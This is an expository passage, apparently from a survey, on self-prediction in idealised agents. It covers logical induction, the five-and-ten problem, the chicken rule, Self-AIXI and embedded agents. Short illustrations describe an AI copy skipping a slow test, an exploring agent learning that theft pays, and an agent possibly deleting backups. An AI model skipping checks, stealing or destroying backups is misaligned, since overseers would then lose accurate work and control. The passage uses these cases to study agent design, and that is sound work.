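A predictor that is one of its own hypotheses can also learn patterns that ordinary Solomonoff induction may miss. For example, in a sequence of zeros and ones, every even-numbered bit might repeat the one before it while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. In 2011, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the rule for the even bits. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that its probability for the correct even bit repeatedly falls well short of 1. A version whose probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1 does learn such rules, but they left open whether it also learns rules that specify only probabilities.

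Kusum proves that the predictor based on a reflective oracle learns both kinds of rule. The proof uses a hypothesis H that follows the rule for the even bits and copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits. A program can look up those forecasts through the oracle, so H is one of the hypotheses the predictor considers. The predictor can therefore do worse than H by at most a fixed total amount, which depends on the length of H's description. The two make identical forecasts for the odd bits, so any shortfall comes from the even bits.

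For example, if describing H takes 100 bits, including a fixed overhead, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, however long the sequence is. The probability it gives the correct even bit approaches 1. The proof doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction, because none of its hypotheses is powerful enough to copy the predictor's forecasts.

The result also covers rules that give only a range. If a computable rule puts the chance of a 1 between 60% and 80% in certain circumstances, and the data source follows that rule, the forecasts in those circumstances approach that range. A person has this kind of partial knowledge if they understand how a machine responds to its inputs but have no idea what the inputs will be.

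### Which oracle?

The definition allows any cutoff for a program that never halts, so an oracle's answers about such programs can encode almost anything. Wyeth and colleagues show that for every probability distribution over sequences, however complex, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. Some reflective oracles are therefore not even limit-computable.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* objects that this arbitrariness affects an agent's beliefs. Solomonoff induction is meant to favour simple hypotheses, but a reflective oracle distributes the probability of endless runs without regard to simplicity. The paper proposes a different oracle, which answers questions only about the average over all hypotheses and gives no weight to endless runs. This oracle requires a program to fix a limit on its queries before it produces each bit, so agents can plan only a fixed number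 of steps ahead, whereas a reflective oracle supports planning without a limit. Each of the new oracles also works for only one prior, while agents with different priors can share a reflective oracle.

The results about games all assume the agents share an oracle, because an oracle's answers are reliable only for programs that use that same oracle. Suppose one of the two drivers has an oracle under which both would keep left, and the other has an oracle under which both would keep right. Each driver responds correctly to the prediction it receives, but that prediction wrongly assumes the other driver uses the same oracle. One driver keeps left and the other keeps right, and since they are facing each other, they block each other on the same side of the road.

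Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and admit that it is hard to justify for players in general. They find it more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, which can use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and the world. They also speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. Copies of one AI system could share an oracle by running the same search over the same list of queries. Agents built by different people would first have to agree on the list and the search, and even then they could use only the answers found so far.

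## Beliefs revised over time by logical induction

A program can approach a reflective oracle or a coherent distribution, but its current answers may be wrong and may stay wrong for a long time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these changing answers as the beliefs of a reasoner who is still thinking. It interprets the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. A program can meet this requirement, and any reasoner that meets it learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

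The uncertainty here is about the results of calculations rather than about observations. Suppose someone knows exactly which program a computer is running, and the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. They have all the information they need but haven't done the calculation. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because a coherent distribution already assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every digit. An agent that tries to predict itself is often in the same position, since it may have its complete source code and still not know what the code will output.

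### A market in sentences

Each sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 70% on day n, it has to buy or sell shares at a price of 70 cents that day.

A slow deductive process releases theorems and never withdraws one. On day n, for example, it might release every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

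The traders are programs that place orders each day. A trader's computing time on day n may grow only polynomially with n, for example as n² or n⁵. Each order is a formula that sets the number of shares based on the prices so far, including today's. The formula can use addition, multiplication, maximums and a restricted kind of division. These operations are all continuous, so a tiny change in prices can't make an order jump.

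One simple trader compares the price of a sentence φ with the price of "not not φ". If φ is 5 cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of "not not φ". It profits from the inconsistency without any information about whether φ is true.

Before the truth is known, a trader's shares are valued under every assignment of truth values that the released theorems don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed limit under any of these assignments on any day, while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. If the process then releases "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least 10 dollars, even if Peano arithmetic proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader that could repeat this forever would exploit the market.

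A logical inductor is a computable market that satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. Traders can still make some money, and this is how the market corrects systematic errors in its prices.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that a good reasoner of this kind should have. They designed logical inductors to satisfy only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from those two.

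A logical inductor can therefore give a sentence a high price before it is proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but takes longer and longer to do so, and nobody can prove in general that it always will. For each n, "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, though the deductive process may not release it until long after day n. A logical inductor still learns to price the nth sentence close to one dollar by day n, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences at a discount and waiting for the payouts. This matters for introspection because a proof about today's prices has to retrace the whole calculation that produced them, and the reasoner needs an opinion about those prices before the proof is available.

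### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm does the following on each day n.

1. It lists the traders. It goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit, and runs each program for the time allowed. If the program doesn't produce a valid formula in time, it counts as placing no order. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader number k joins on day k, so only finitely many are active at once.
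2. It gives them budgets. Each trader has one copy with a budget of 1 dollar, another with 2 dollars, and so on. The algorithm scales down a copy's orders if they could otherwise take its losses beyond its budget.
3. It combines the orders. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ and adds them all up. On any given day, the copies with very large budgets all place the same order, so the infinite sum reduces to a finite formula.
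4. It searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, however the sentences turn out. It does this by trying one list of fractions after another.

A fixed-point argument shows that the search in step 4 succeeds. It uses a function that adjusts a trial price for each sentence in the combined order. The function adds to each price the number of shares of that sentence the order would buy at the trial prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. It then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. The function is continuous and maps a cube, with one dimension for each sentence, to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

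At the unchanged prices, the combined order can only buy shares at a dollar or sell them for nothing, so it can't make a profit. If it bought a share for less than a dollar, the adjustment would raise the price, and if it sold one for more than nothing, the adjustment would lower it. These prices might not be rational numbers, but because the orders change continuously with prices, rational prices close enough to them keep the possible gain below 1/2ⁿ.

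Suppose only two traders are interested in a sentence priced at p dollars. The first buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is below 60 cents. The second sells p − 0.4 shares when the price is above 40 cents. If they have equal weight, the algorithm can set the price at 50 cents, where the first buys 0.1 shares and the second sells 0.1. If the first has three times the weight of the second, the price is 55 cents.

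The combined order gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, which never exceeds one dollar. Now suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. One of its copies would have a large enough budget to exploit it too. That copy makes up a fixed fraction of the combined order, and the weighted losses of all the other copies come to at most 2 dollars. The combined order would therefore make unlimited profit, contradicting the one-dollar limit.

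The result depends on choosing the prices after the traders' formulas are known. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves a related result, that no computable trading rule makes a profit on every computable series of prices. This allows each rule to fail on a different series, whereas a logical inductor is a single series of prices that no efficient trader can exploit.

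### A trader that jumps at a threshold

Let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 80 cents". The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists, because a program calculates the prices and arithmetic can describe that program.

Suppose a trader buys one share of Sₙ if the price is below 80 cents and otherwise sells one. If the price is below 80 cents, Sₙ is true, so the share pays a dollar and the trader gains more than 20 cents. If the price is 80 cents or more, Sₙ is false, so the trader owes nothing and keeps the whole price. By waiting for each result before betting again, the trader could limit its risk and still make unlimited profit, so no market could satisfy the criterion if this trader were allowed.

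The fixed-point argument also fails for this trader. The adjustment moves every price below 80 cents up to a dollar and every other price down to zero, so no price stays the same.

The continuity requirement rules this trader out. A permitted trader can approximate it by buying 100 × (0.80 − p) shares when the price is p dollars, up to one share, and selling when that number is negative. The table compares the two traders.

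| Price of Sₙ | Sₙ is | Jumping trader | Its profit | Gradual trader | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cents | true | buys 1 share | 30 cents | buys 1 share | 30 cents |
| 79.5 cents | true | buys 1 share | 20.5 cents | buys 0.5 shares | about 10 cents |
| 79.99 cents | true | buys 1 share | about 20 cents | buys 0.01 shares | 0.2 cents |
| 80 cents | false | sells 1 share | 80 cents | no order | nothing |
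| 80.01 cents | false | sells 1 share | about 80 cents | sells 0.01 shares | 0.8 cents |
| 90 cents | false | sells 1 share | 90 cents | sells 1 share | 90 cents |

A steeper formula would make more money close to 80 cents. But any continuous formula that buys below some price and sells above it must do neither at that price, and the algorithm can set the market price there. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the traders as seeing prices only to finite precision, and argue that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs some restriction of this kind.

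The existence proofs for the reflection principle and for reflective oracles handled the same jump by allowing any answer exactly at the threshold. In logical induction, the traders' formulas must change gradually across the threshold, so an ordinary continuous function is enough.

### Why the price approaches 80 cents

Suppose the price of Sₙ were below 79 cents on infinitely many of the days n. The gradual trader would buy on those days and gain at least 21 cents per share. It can limit its risk by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. Its profits would then grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make unlimited profit by selling. In the same way, traders with steeper formulas rule out prices below 79.9 cents or above 80.1 cents on infinitely many days, and likewise for any smaller gap around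 80 cents. The price of Sₙ on day n must therefore converge to 80 cents. The same holds for any other fraction strictly between 0 and 1, so the price of a sentence like W, which had probability 0.3 under the reflection principle, would approach 30 cents.

The step that sets prices uses only the orders, not the meaning of Sₙ. The price ends up near 80 cents because some traders on the list have formulas that suit this sentence, while traders that push the price elsewhere use up their budgets.

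Garrabrant and colleagues compare the situation to having a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10 tomorrow morning, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Like Alice's belief about her promotion, your confidence can't settle clearly above or below 80%, and it ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side the scanner will show.

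On day 1,000, for example, the price might be 79.9998 cents, which makes the sentence true, or 80.0003 cents, which makes it false. Someone with enough time can find out which by repeating the calculation. On later days, the price of that sentence moves towards a dollar if it is true or towards zero if it is false.

The sentences also have to be true about 80% of the time. If they were true on 90% of days, a trader could buy a share each day for about 80 cents and gain 10 cents on average. If they were true on 70% of days, the trader could gain the same amount by selling. At 80%, neither buying nor selling is profitable on average, and no efficient method can pick out days on which either would be.

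However, the frequency may never converge. The general theorem guarantees only that it comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to 80%. In between, it can drift, because traders with limited budgets have to wait for results. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a block have the same truth value, which depends on a digit of π that is too hard to calculate in time. A price of 50 cents is sensible for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, far more than half of all the sentences so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. Another of their theorems avoids this by considering only days so far apart that a trader can work out each result before the next bet. On those days, the frequency with which Sₙ is true converges to 80%.

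### Introspection with error margins

The introspection theorem extends this to other beliefs. Take a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that an efficient program can write down, and let pₙ be the price of φₙ on day n. Choose a lower bound aₙ and an upper bound bₙ for each day, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day n:

- if pₙ is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the claim "aₙ < pₙ < bₙ" has a price above 1 − εₙ;
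- if pₙ is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, the same claim has a price below εₙ.

Suppose the bounds are 60 and 80 cents and today's margin is 1 cent. If the price of φₙ is 70 cents, a reasoner that has learned the pattern is almost certain that the price is between 60 and 80 cents. If the price is 85 cents, the reasoner is almost certain that the price is outside that range. If the price is 79.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing.

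The proof again uses a gradual trader. When the price of φₙ is clearly between the bounds, a long enough calculation can prove that it is. A trader could therefore buy shares in that claim whenever they were too cheap and wait for the proofs. The trader bases the size of its orders on how far the price is inside the bounds, which keeps its formula continuous.

The price of Sₙ must end up inside the margin around 80 cents. With the bounds at 0 and 80 cents, the claim about the price amounts to Sₙ itself. If the price stayed outside the margin, the theorem would imply that it approaches either a dollar or zero, but it converges to 80 cents. So the reasoner becomes almost certain that its price for Sₙ is between 79 and 81 cents, but only about 80% confident that it is below 80.

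The outer reflection principle gives the same two guarantees with complete certainty and doesn't require a pattern. A logical inductor's guarantees are weaker because a small error remains each day and the reasoner has to learn the pattern first. The advantage of a logical inductor is that a program can calculate its beliefs. A related theorem covers the reasoner's trust in its own later prices.

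### Why it helps that beliefs have dates

The price of S₁₀₀ on day 100 is an ordinary fraction that a program calculates in finite time. S₁₀₀ is therefore either true or false, and the deductive process eventually proves or disproves it. Logical induction needs neither truth-value gaps nor the infinitesimals that the 2013 distribution required.

That distribution had trouble with the sentence Z, "my probability is 0". Adding a date turns Z into "my price today is 0", and a logical inductor's price for this sentence approaches zero. On a day when the price is a hundredth of a cent, the sentence is false, so the price is too high by only that amount.

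The diagonal argument still applies when sentences refer to prices on particular days. As we saw, every program that always halts misjudges some sentence of this kind. A logical inductor misjudges "my price today is below 50 cents" because the sentence is true if that day's price is below 50 cents and false otherwise. But the reasoner can correct the price later without changing the sentence's truth value, since the sentence refers only to that day's price.

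The price of any fixed sentence converges over time, and the limits form a coherent distribution. Like the distributions Mercier and colleagues constructed, this one is limit-computable but not computable. The introspection theorem doesn't apply to the limits, because a sentence about its own final price doesn't refer to a particular day on which the reasoner could be right about it.

The limits also can't satisfy the Gaifman condition, because no computable method's prices can converge to a coherent distribution that satisfies it. This leaves the reasoner permanently unsure about some general claims. It learns to expect that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has fewer than a million symbols, or fewer than any other number a program can calculate. But its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never converges to a dollar.

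Levine suggests using logical induction when an agent faces an unfamiliar program and hasn't yet found a proof about what it will do. The agent could treat the price that logical induction assigns to "this program cooperates" as its current confidence in that statement, and revise it as more theorems are proved. This would let the agent act before the proof search ends, although the price might still be badly wrong.

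### No guarantee for any particular day

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we set all its prices to zero on day 23, or even if we make its prices badly wrong for the first million years. Traders can make only a finite profit on finitely many days, and the logical induction criterion rules out only unlimited profit. The criterion therefore doesn't limit how wrong the reasoner can be on any given day.

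Nor can we calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem and any error size, and return a day after which the theorem's price stays within that error of a dollar. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. For smaller and smaller errors, check whether the price is still too low after the day that the program returned.

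If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it isn't, its price converges to less than a dollar, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic, so no program can calculate the waiting times.

In the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one participant argued that results about the limit are encouraging only if methods with such guarantees usually also do well in a reasonable time. The participant compared logical induction to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem known to have no efficient solution, which would not be taken as a sign that the problem is easy in practice.

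The objection is hard to answer for waiting times, but the algorithm gives one finite bound. Since the combined order never gains more than one dollar, and the other copies can lose at most two, trader k's copy with budget b can't gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. Suppose the gradual trader for Sₙ were tenth on the list and had a budget of one dollar. It could gain at most 6,144 dollars, so it could profit from a full share at a price at least a cent too low fewer than 30,000 times. This limits how many of the market's mistakes the trader can exploit, but not when those mistakes happen. The bound also quickly becomes useless for traders further down the list. If the trader were hundredth, the limit would be more than 10³¹ such mistakes.

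### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction and don't intend it for practical use. They call its running time "abysmal" but give no figure for it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

The algorithm is slow because, to enforce the budgets, it has to consider every combination of truth values that the theorems proved so far leave open. Thirty unrelated sentences have more than a billion combinations. The algorithm also has to try lists of prices until one works, and repeat all of this each day with more traders.

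A smaller market could run faster. The method still works if the traders are restricted to linear time, though the reasoner then learns fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest limiting the market to one subject, admitting only very simple traders, and finding approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent, which improves a guess in many small steps. They leave open whether such a market would learn logical patterns well.

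Even a fast version of the algorithm couldn't be directed at a particular question. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, can't make it spend its time on related sentences. Neither can an agent that needs to know by tomorrow what one part of its own code will do.

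## Can an agent still predict what it will do?

An agent that chooses by comparing the results of its options needs beliefs about acts it won't perform. If it can also predict its own choice, some of these beliefs are about situations it knows will never happen, and ordinary logic and probability put almost no limits on them. Whereas a contrary program makes its predictor wrong, this agent may choose badly because of a prediction that is correct.

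### Probabilities for one's own acts

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should predict its own choice while deliberating. In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision model should assign no probabilities to the acts the agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The claim covers only an agent's predictions about the choice it is currently making, so people may still predict what they will do next year, and an onlooker may predict what they will do now.

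One argument for this view uses bets. On a common account, someone who is 70% confident of rain regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Suppose someone who hardly cares whether they drink tea or coffee can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if they choose tea. They will buy it for 70 cents and then choose tea, but they would do the same at 20 or 90 cents, so we can't infer from the price what they expected to drink. Critics of the view, among them James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek, reply that this shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such beliefs. Offering the bet changes what the person expects to do, but that doesn't show they had no expectation beforehand.

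Levi also argued that an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility. If an agent is certain that it will choose the best option, and has worked out which one that is, it is also certain that it will not choose any other. It then has only one option and nothing to decide. The critics answer that people can be fairly confident of what they will choose without being certain, and some decisions seem to require this. For example, someone hiding from a pursuer who knows them well should treat their own leaning towards the attic as evidence that the pursuer will look there.

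It is hard to stop a computer program from predicting its own actions. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an agent that knows its own source code and gives probability 1 to every logical truth already knows what it will do. An agent with limited computing power might not know, but it could still find out.

An agent's prediction of its own act causes trouble for evidential decision theory, which rates each act by its expected payoff given that the agent performs it. The probability of a result given an act is the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain it won't perform the act, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The agent can avoid the division by not assigning probabilities to its acts, but then it needs another way to work out what each act would lead to.

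### The five-and-ten problem

One alternative is to use proofs. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its surroundings as two programs that can refer to each other's code:

- The universe outputs 10 if the agent takes the ten, and 5 if the agent takes the five.
- The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if the agent takes the five, the universe outputs x, and if the agent takes the ten, the universe outputs y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise, it takes the ten.

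If the search is long enough, it succeeds and the agent takes the five, even though the five is worth less. Let V be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, the universe outputs 5, and if the agent takes the ten, the universe outputs 0".

1. Suppose that V is provable. Then the agent finds a proof and takes the five.
2. The universe outputs 5, so the first half of V is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. In ordinary logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of V is true as well.
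4. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, because they rely only on the code of the two programs. It therefore proves "if V is provable, then V".
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves V.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's search is finite, so "provable" here has to mean "provable within the limit of the search". A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length covers this case.

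The proof of V, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious, contains no mistake, so more thinking doesn't help the agent. The agent takes the five because of the proof, and doing so makes V true.

This agent is biased towards the five, since it takes the five when it finds a suitable proof. A fairer agent would accept any proof about the two payoffs and take whichever bill the proof favours. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it can derive the payoffs from the universe's code in a few lines. However, a spurious proof doesn't have to trace how the universe works, so it hardly gets longer when the universe gets more complicated. If we make the universe's code harder to follow without changing what it does, the shortest proof is a spurious one.

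Adding uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can reason the same way about the case in which it does. If the agent is uncertain about its own hardware, it gives every act a positive probability, which avoids dividing by zero, but the resulting beliefs may be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that if it goes right, it is probably malfunctioning and other bad things are likely to follow. So it goes left, even if the right path is better.

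People have similar thoughts. Someone about to take the ten might say they would have to be blind to take the five. This is harmless because the absurd belief is about the worse option.

### The chicken rule

A proof-based agent can protect itself from spurious proofs by making its choice unpredictable to itself. Before comparing payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take the five or a proof that it won't take the ten. If it finds one, it immediately takes the bill it has just proved it won't take. AI researchers call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

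If the agent found a proof that it won't take the ten, it would take the ten. This could be proved in the theory by tracing the agent's program step by step, so the theory would prove both that the agent takes the ten and that it doesn't. A consistent theory therefore contains no proof within the search limit that the agent won't take the ten, and the agent never has to take the ten in response to one.

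This also rules out V. A proof of V needs only a few more lines to become a proof that the agent won't take the ten. According to V, the universe outputs 0 if the agent takes the ten, but according to the universe's code, it outputs 10 in that case. It can't output both, so the agent doesn't take the ten. If the first search allows slightly longer proofs than the second, the second search can't find a proof of V. The argument is weaker in a complicated universe, where proving that the ten pays 10 may take more lines than the first search allows.

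The chicken rule restricts self-prediction rather than self-reference. The agent can still form sentences about its own choice, but it can't prove or disprove them before it chooses. Running the agent's program and writing down each step gives a proof of what it does, but that proof is too long for the agent to find before it acts. An observer whose stronger theory includes the statement that the agent's theory is consistent can predict the agent with a much shorter proof. This is similar to Tarski's hierarchy, where a higher level can supply what a lower level lacks.

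This makes planning harder. Suppose an agent wants to buy paint on Friday because it will paint on Saturday. If it applies the chicken rule again on Saturday, with the same theory and search limit, it can't prove on Friday that it will paint. A short proof that it will paint would lead it to do something else on Saturday.

The rule also affects safety guarantees. If it covers deleting the backups, the agent's theory has no short proof that the agent won't delete them. If the theory is inconsistent, the agent might delete them because it has proved that it won't.

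Agents that use probabilities can follow a similar rule. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent that becomes too sure of its action should take a different one. This is a form of epsilon-exploration, in which an agent occasionally tries each act to learn from the results. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

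Even then, the agent may learn the wrong lesson. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or sees no point in punishing a single anomaly. The agent would learn from such experiments that stealing benefits it. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in its code and not hire it.

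### A likely ten against a certain five

The probabilistic reflection principle makes a system's beliefs about its own probabilities almost exactly right, so one might hope that it would also prevent absurd beliefs about acts. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed that it doesn't. Let G be a sentence that is provably equivalent to "the probability of G is below 0.1". Like the sentence W, it must have exactly the probability it mentions, here 0.1. An agent can choose between two options:

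- Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true.
- Option B pays 5.

Option A is worth 9 on average, so the agent should take it. Yet the following beliefs appear to satisfy the principle:

- The agent takes B with probability 1 and A with probability 0.
- The probability of G is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 given that the agent takes B.
- The agent is certain that its own probability for taking A is smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, though not necessarily zero.
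- The agent is certain that, by its own probabilities, G is more than 50% likely given that it takes A.

Under these beliefs, A is worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as it predicted. The overall probability of G is an average of its probabilities given A and given B, weighted by how likely each act is. Since A has probability zero, the probability of G given A can take any value without affecting this average.

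The third belief prevents a division by zero. As with the sentence Z, the system's symbol for its own probabilities can stand for an infinitesimal when the actual probability is 0. The agent can therefore divide one infinitesimal by another and get an ordinary number, but the reflection principle doesn't constrain that number.

Another participant replied that the principle is difficult to strengthen. It makes the agent certain of a correct description of its own probabilities, but that description can still be false in the imagined case where the agent takes A. If we required the description to hold there too, A would look worse than B even in that case, and the agent would have no reason to take A.

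The chicken rule, under which the agent takes an action A whenever its probability of taking A is 0, doesn't fix this problem. The agent can then coherently imagine a world in which it takes A, but only one in which it assigns probability 0 to taking A, and therefore to that world being real.

The same participant suggested describing the decision as a function from acts to payoffs. The agent would work out the expected payoff of each option directly, without supposing that it takes that option. It would value A at 9 and B at 5, and take A. The method works here because whoever wrote the function has already separated the agent's act from the rest of the world. An agent that is part of the world has to find the function itself, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that making this separation is most of the difficulty.

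### An agent that models its own policy

Agents might learn the function from experience. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the standard ideal of a learning agent, uses a form of Solomonoff induction to predict how its environment will respond to its acts. It then plans by working through every possible sequence of future acts and observations. It calculates its best future choices instead of predicting them, but this requires an enormous search at every step.

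In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses an act after any given history. The average of its hypotheses about its policy, weighted by their current probabilities, serves as its self-model. At each step, the agent does the following:

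1. For each act, it estimates the total reward it will receive if it takes that act now and then behaves as its self-model predicts. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
2. It takes the act with the highest estimate.
3. It updates its beliefs about its policy based on the act, and its beliefs about the environment based on what it observes next.

In step 2, the agent often does slightly better than its self-model predicted. The self-model gradually learns this and starts to predict further improvements. Similarly, a chess player might trade pieces because they know they usually play endgames well, without working out how this one will go. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

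Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions, including that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. Meeting this assumption is another grain of truth problem. Simply adding the missing policy to the list of policies considered doesn't solve it, because a longer list changes the self-model, which changes the policy. Catt and colleagues left the choice of a suitable list to future work.

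Wyeth and colleagues solved this part of the problem with a reflective oracle. As for games, they used the class of strategies that a program can carry out with one fixed oracle. Self-AIXI's policy belongs to this class for the same reason that a best response does. In one version of the theorem, an ordinary program must be able to calculate the average over environments to any desired precision. No program can list all the environments that can be calculated this way, so this version can't cover them all at once. The other version removes this difficulty by letting the environments use the same oracle as the agent.

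Wyeth and colleagues also found that one of the original formulas, apparently unintentionally, evaluates an act without first updating the self-model on that act. Suppose someone is deciding whether to skip today's training session. Under this formula, skipping would not change their estimate of how likely they are to train tomorrow. In the corrected version, skipping is evidence that they tend to skip training, so they also have to count the sessions they would probably miss later.

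### Beliefs about a path not taken

The other assumption is that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, if the agent takes an arbitrary action instead of one its self-model would choose, the self-model's later behaviour doesn't fall much further short of optimal. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues don't address the assumption, but note that nobody has proved it for any combination of policies and environments. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, it fails for agents whose beliefs come from Solomonoff induction.

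An agent that mispredicts its own actions can make bad choices. Suppose that every morning, an agent can go left and collect 5 dollars, or go right into a room with two boxes. It knows that one box contains 10 dollars and the other is empty. If it ever entered the room, it would compare the boxes and open the full one. But its self-model gives a 60% probability to opening the empty box, so going right seems worth only 4 dollars, and the agent goes left.

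The self-model learns only from what the agent does, so it may never correct the mistake. Having the right policy on the list doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees accurate predictions only for the history that actually happens. As with options A and B, the agent correctly predicts what it will do but not what would happen if it did something else.

One remedy is to plan further ahead. An agent that plans two steps ahead would see that it can go right and then open the full box. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that agents don't need the extra assumption if the number of steps they plan ahead grows without limit. But this brings back much of the planning that self-prediction was meant to replace.

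Another remedy is to make the agent explore. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) have Self-AIXI act at random with a small probability at each step. The agent in the example would then keep entering the room occasionally, and its self-model would learn which box it opens. They prove that, given a grain of truth, the agent's performance eventually stays within a chosen margin of the best possible. A smaller margin requires less frequent random acts, but the agent can never stop exploring, so it can never become certain of its next act and the security guard's problem applies to it too.

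Kim and Lee also describe a simpler agent, AIQI, which predicts only how much reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment or its policy. This is still self-prediction, because the reward depends on what the agent does later. AIQI therefore also needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can provide. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. To guarantee performance within 0.1 of the best, the proof requires AIQI to explore with probability at most one in a thousand.

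AIQI has to learn from its own behaviour. If it learns from a record of someone else's actions, it predicts the reward that would follow if that person stayed in control. A learner who has only watched a reckless driver might conclude that motorways are too dangerous to use, even if the learner would drive on them safely.

### An agent inside its own model

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. It uses its actions to learn only about its policy, and its observations to learn only about its environment. This is a drawback when the environment contains things that resemble the agent. For example, if a company runs many copies of an AI system and one copy notices that it has started to skip a slow test, that copy has reason to suspect that the others are skipping it too.

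The embedded agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can draw this conclusion. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that produces both the agent's actions and its observations, so every action and observation updates the same set of beliefs.

To evaluate an act, the agent supposes that it takes the act and gives less weight to universes in which it was unlikely to do so. It then takes the act with the highest expected reward. If the universes are deterministic, its act is already fixed in each one, but the agent still behaves as though it were choosing which universe to live in.

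To avoid dividing by zero, the agent must give every act a positive probability after every possible history. The paper calls this a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random guarantees this. But a grain of uncertainty ensures only that the agent has some belief about each act, and the cosmic ray example shows that such a belief may be unreasonable. The guarantee that predictions become accurate again covers only the history that actually happens.

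The agent's hypotheses must also include its own universe. That universe contains the agent, whose choices depend on the average over all the hypotheses, including this one. The paper's solution is the reflective universal inductor, an average over universes that are programs with access to that average. They access it through the paper's alternative to a reflective oracle, which limits how far ahead an agent can plan. This oracle's definition is also circular, but the paper proves that a consistent solution exists.

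An embedded agent whose hypotheses include its own universe learns over time to predict both its actions and its observations accurately. What it learns depends partly on its initial beliefs, because an agent that started with different beliefs might act differently and would then learn to predict those actions instead.

### Several predictions that would each come true

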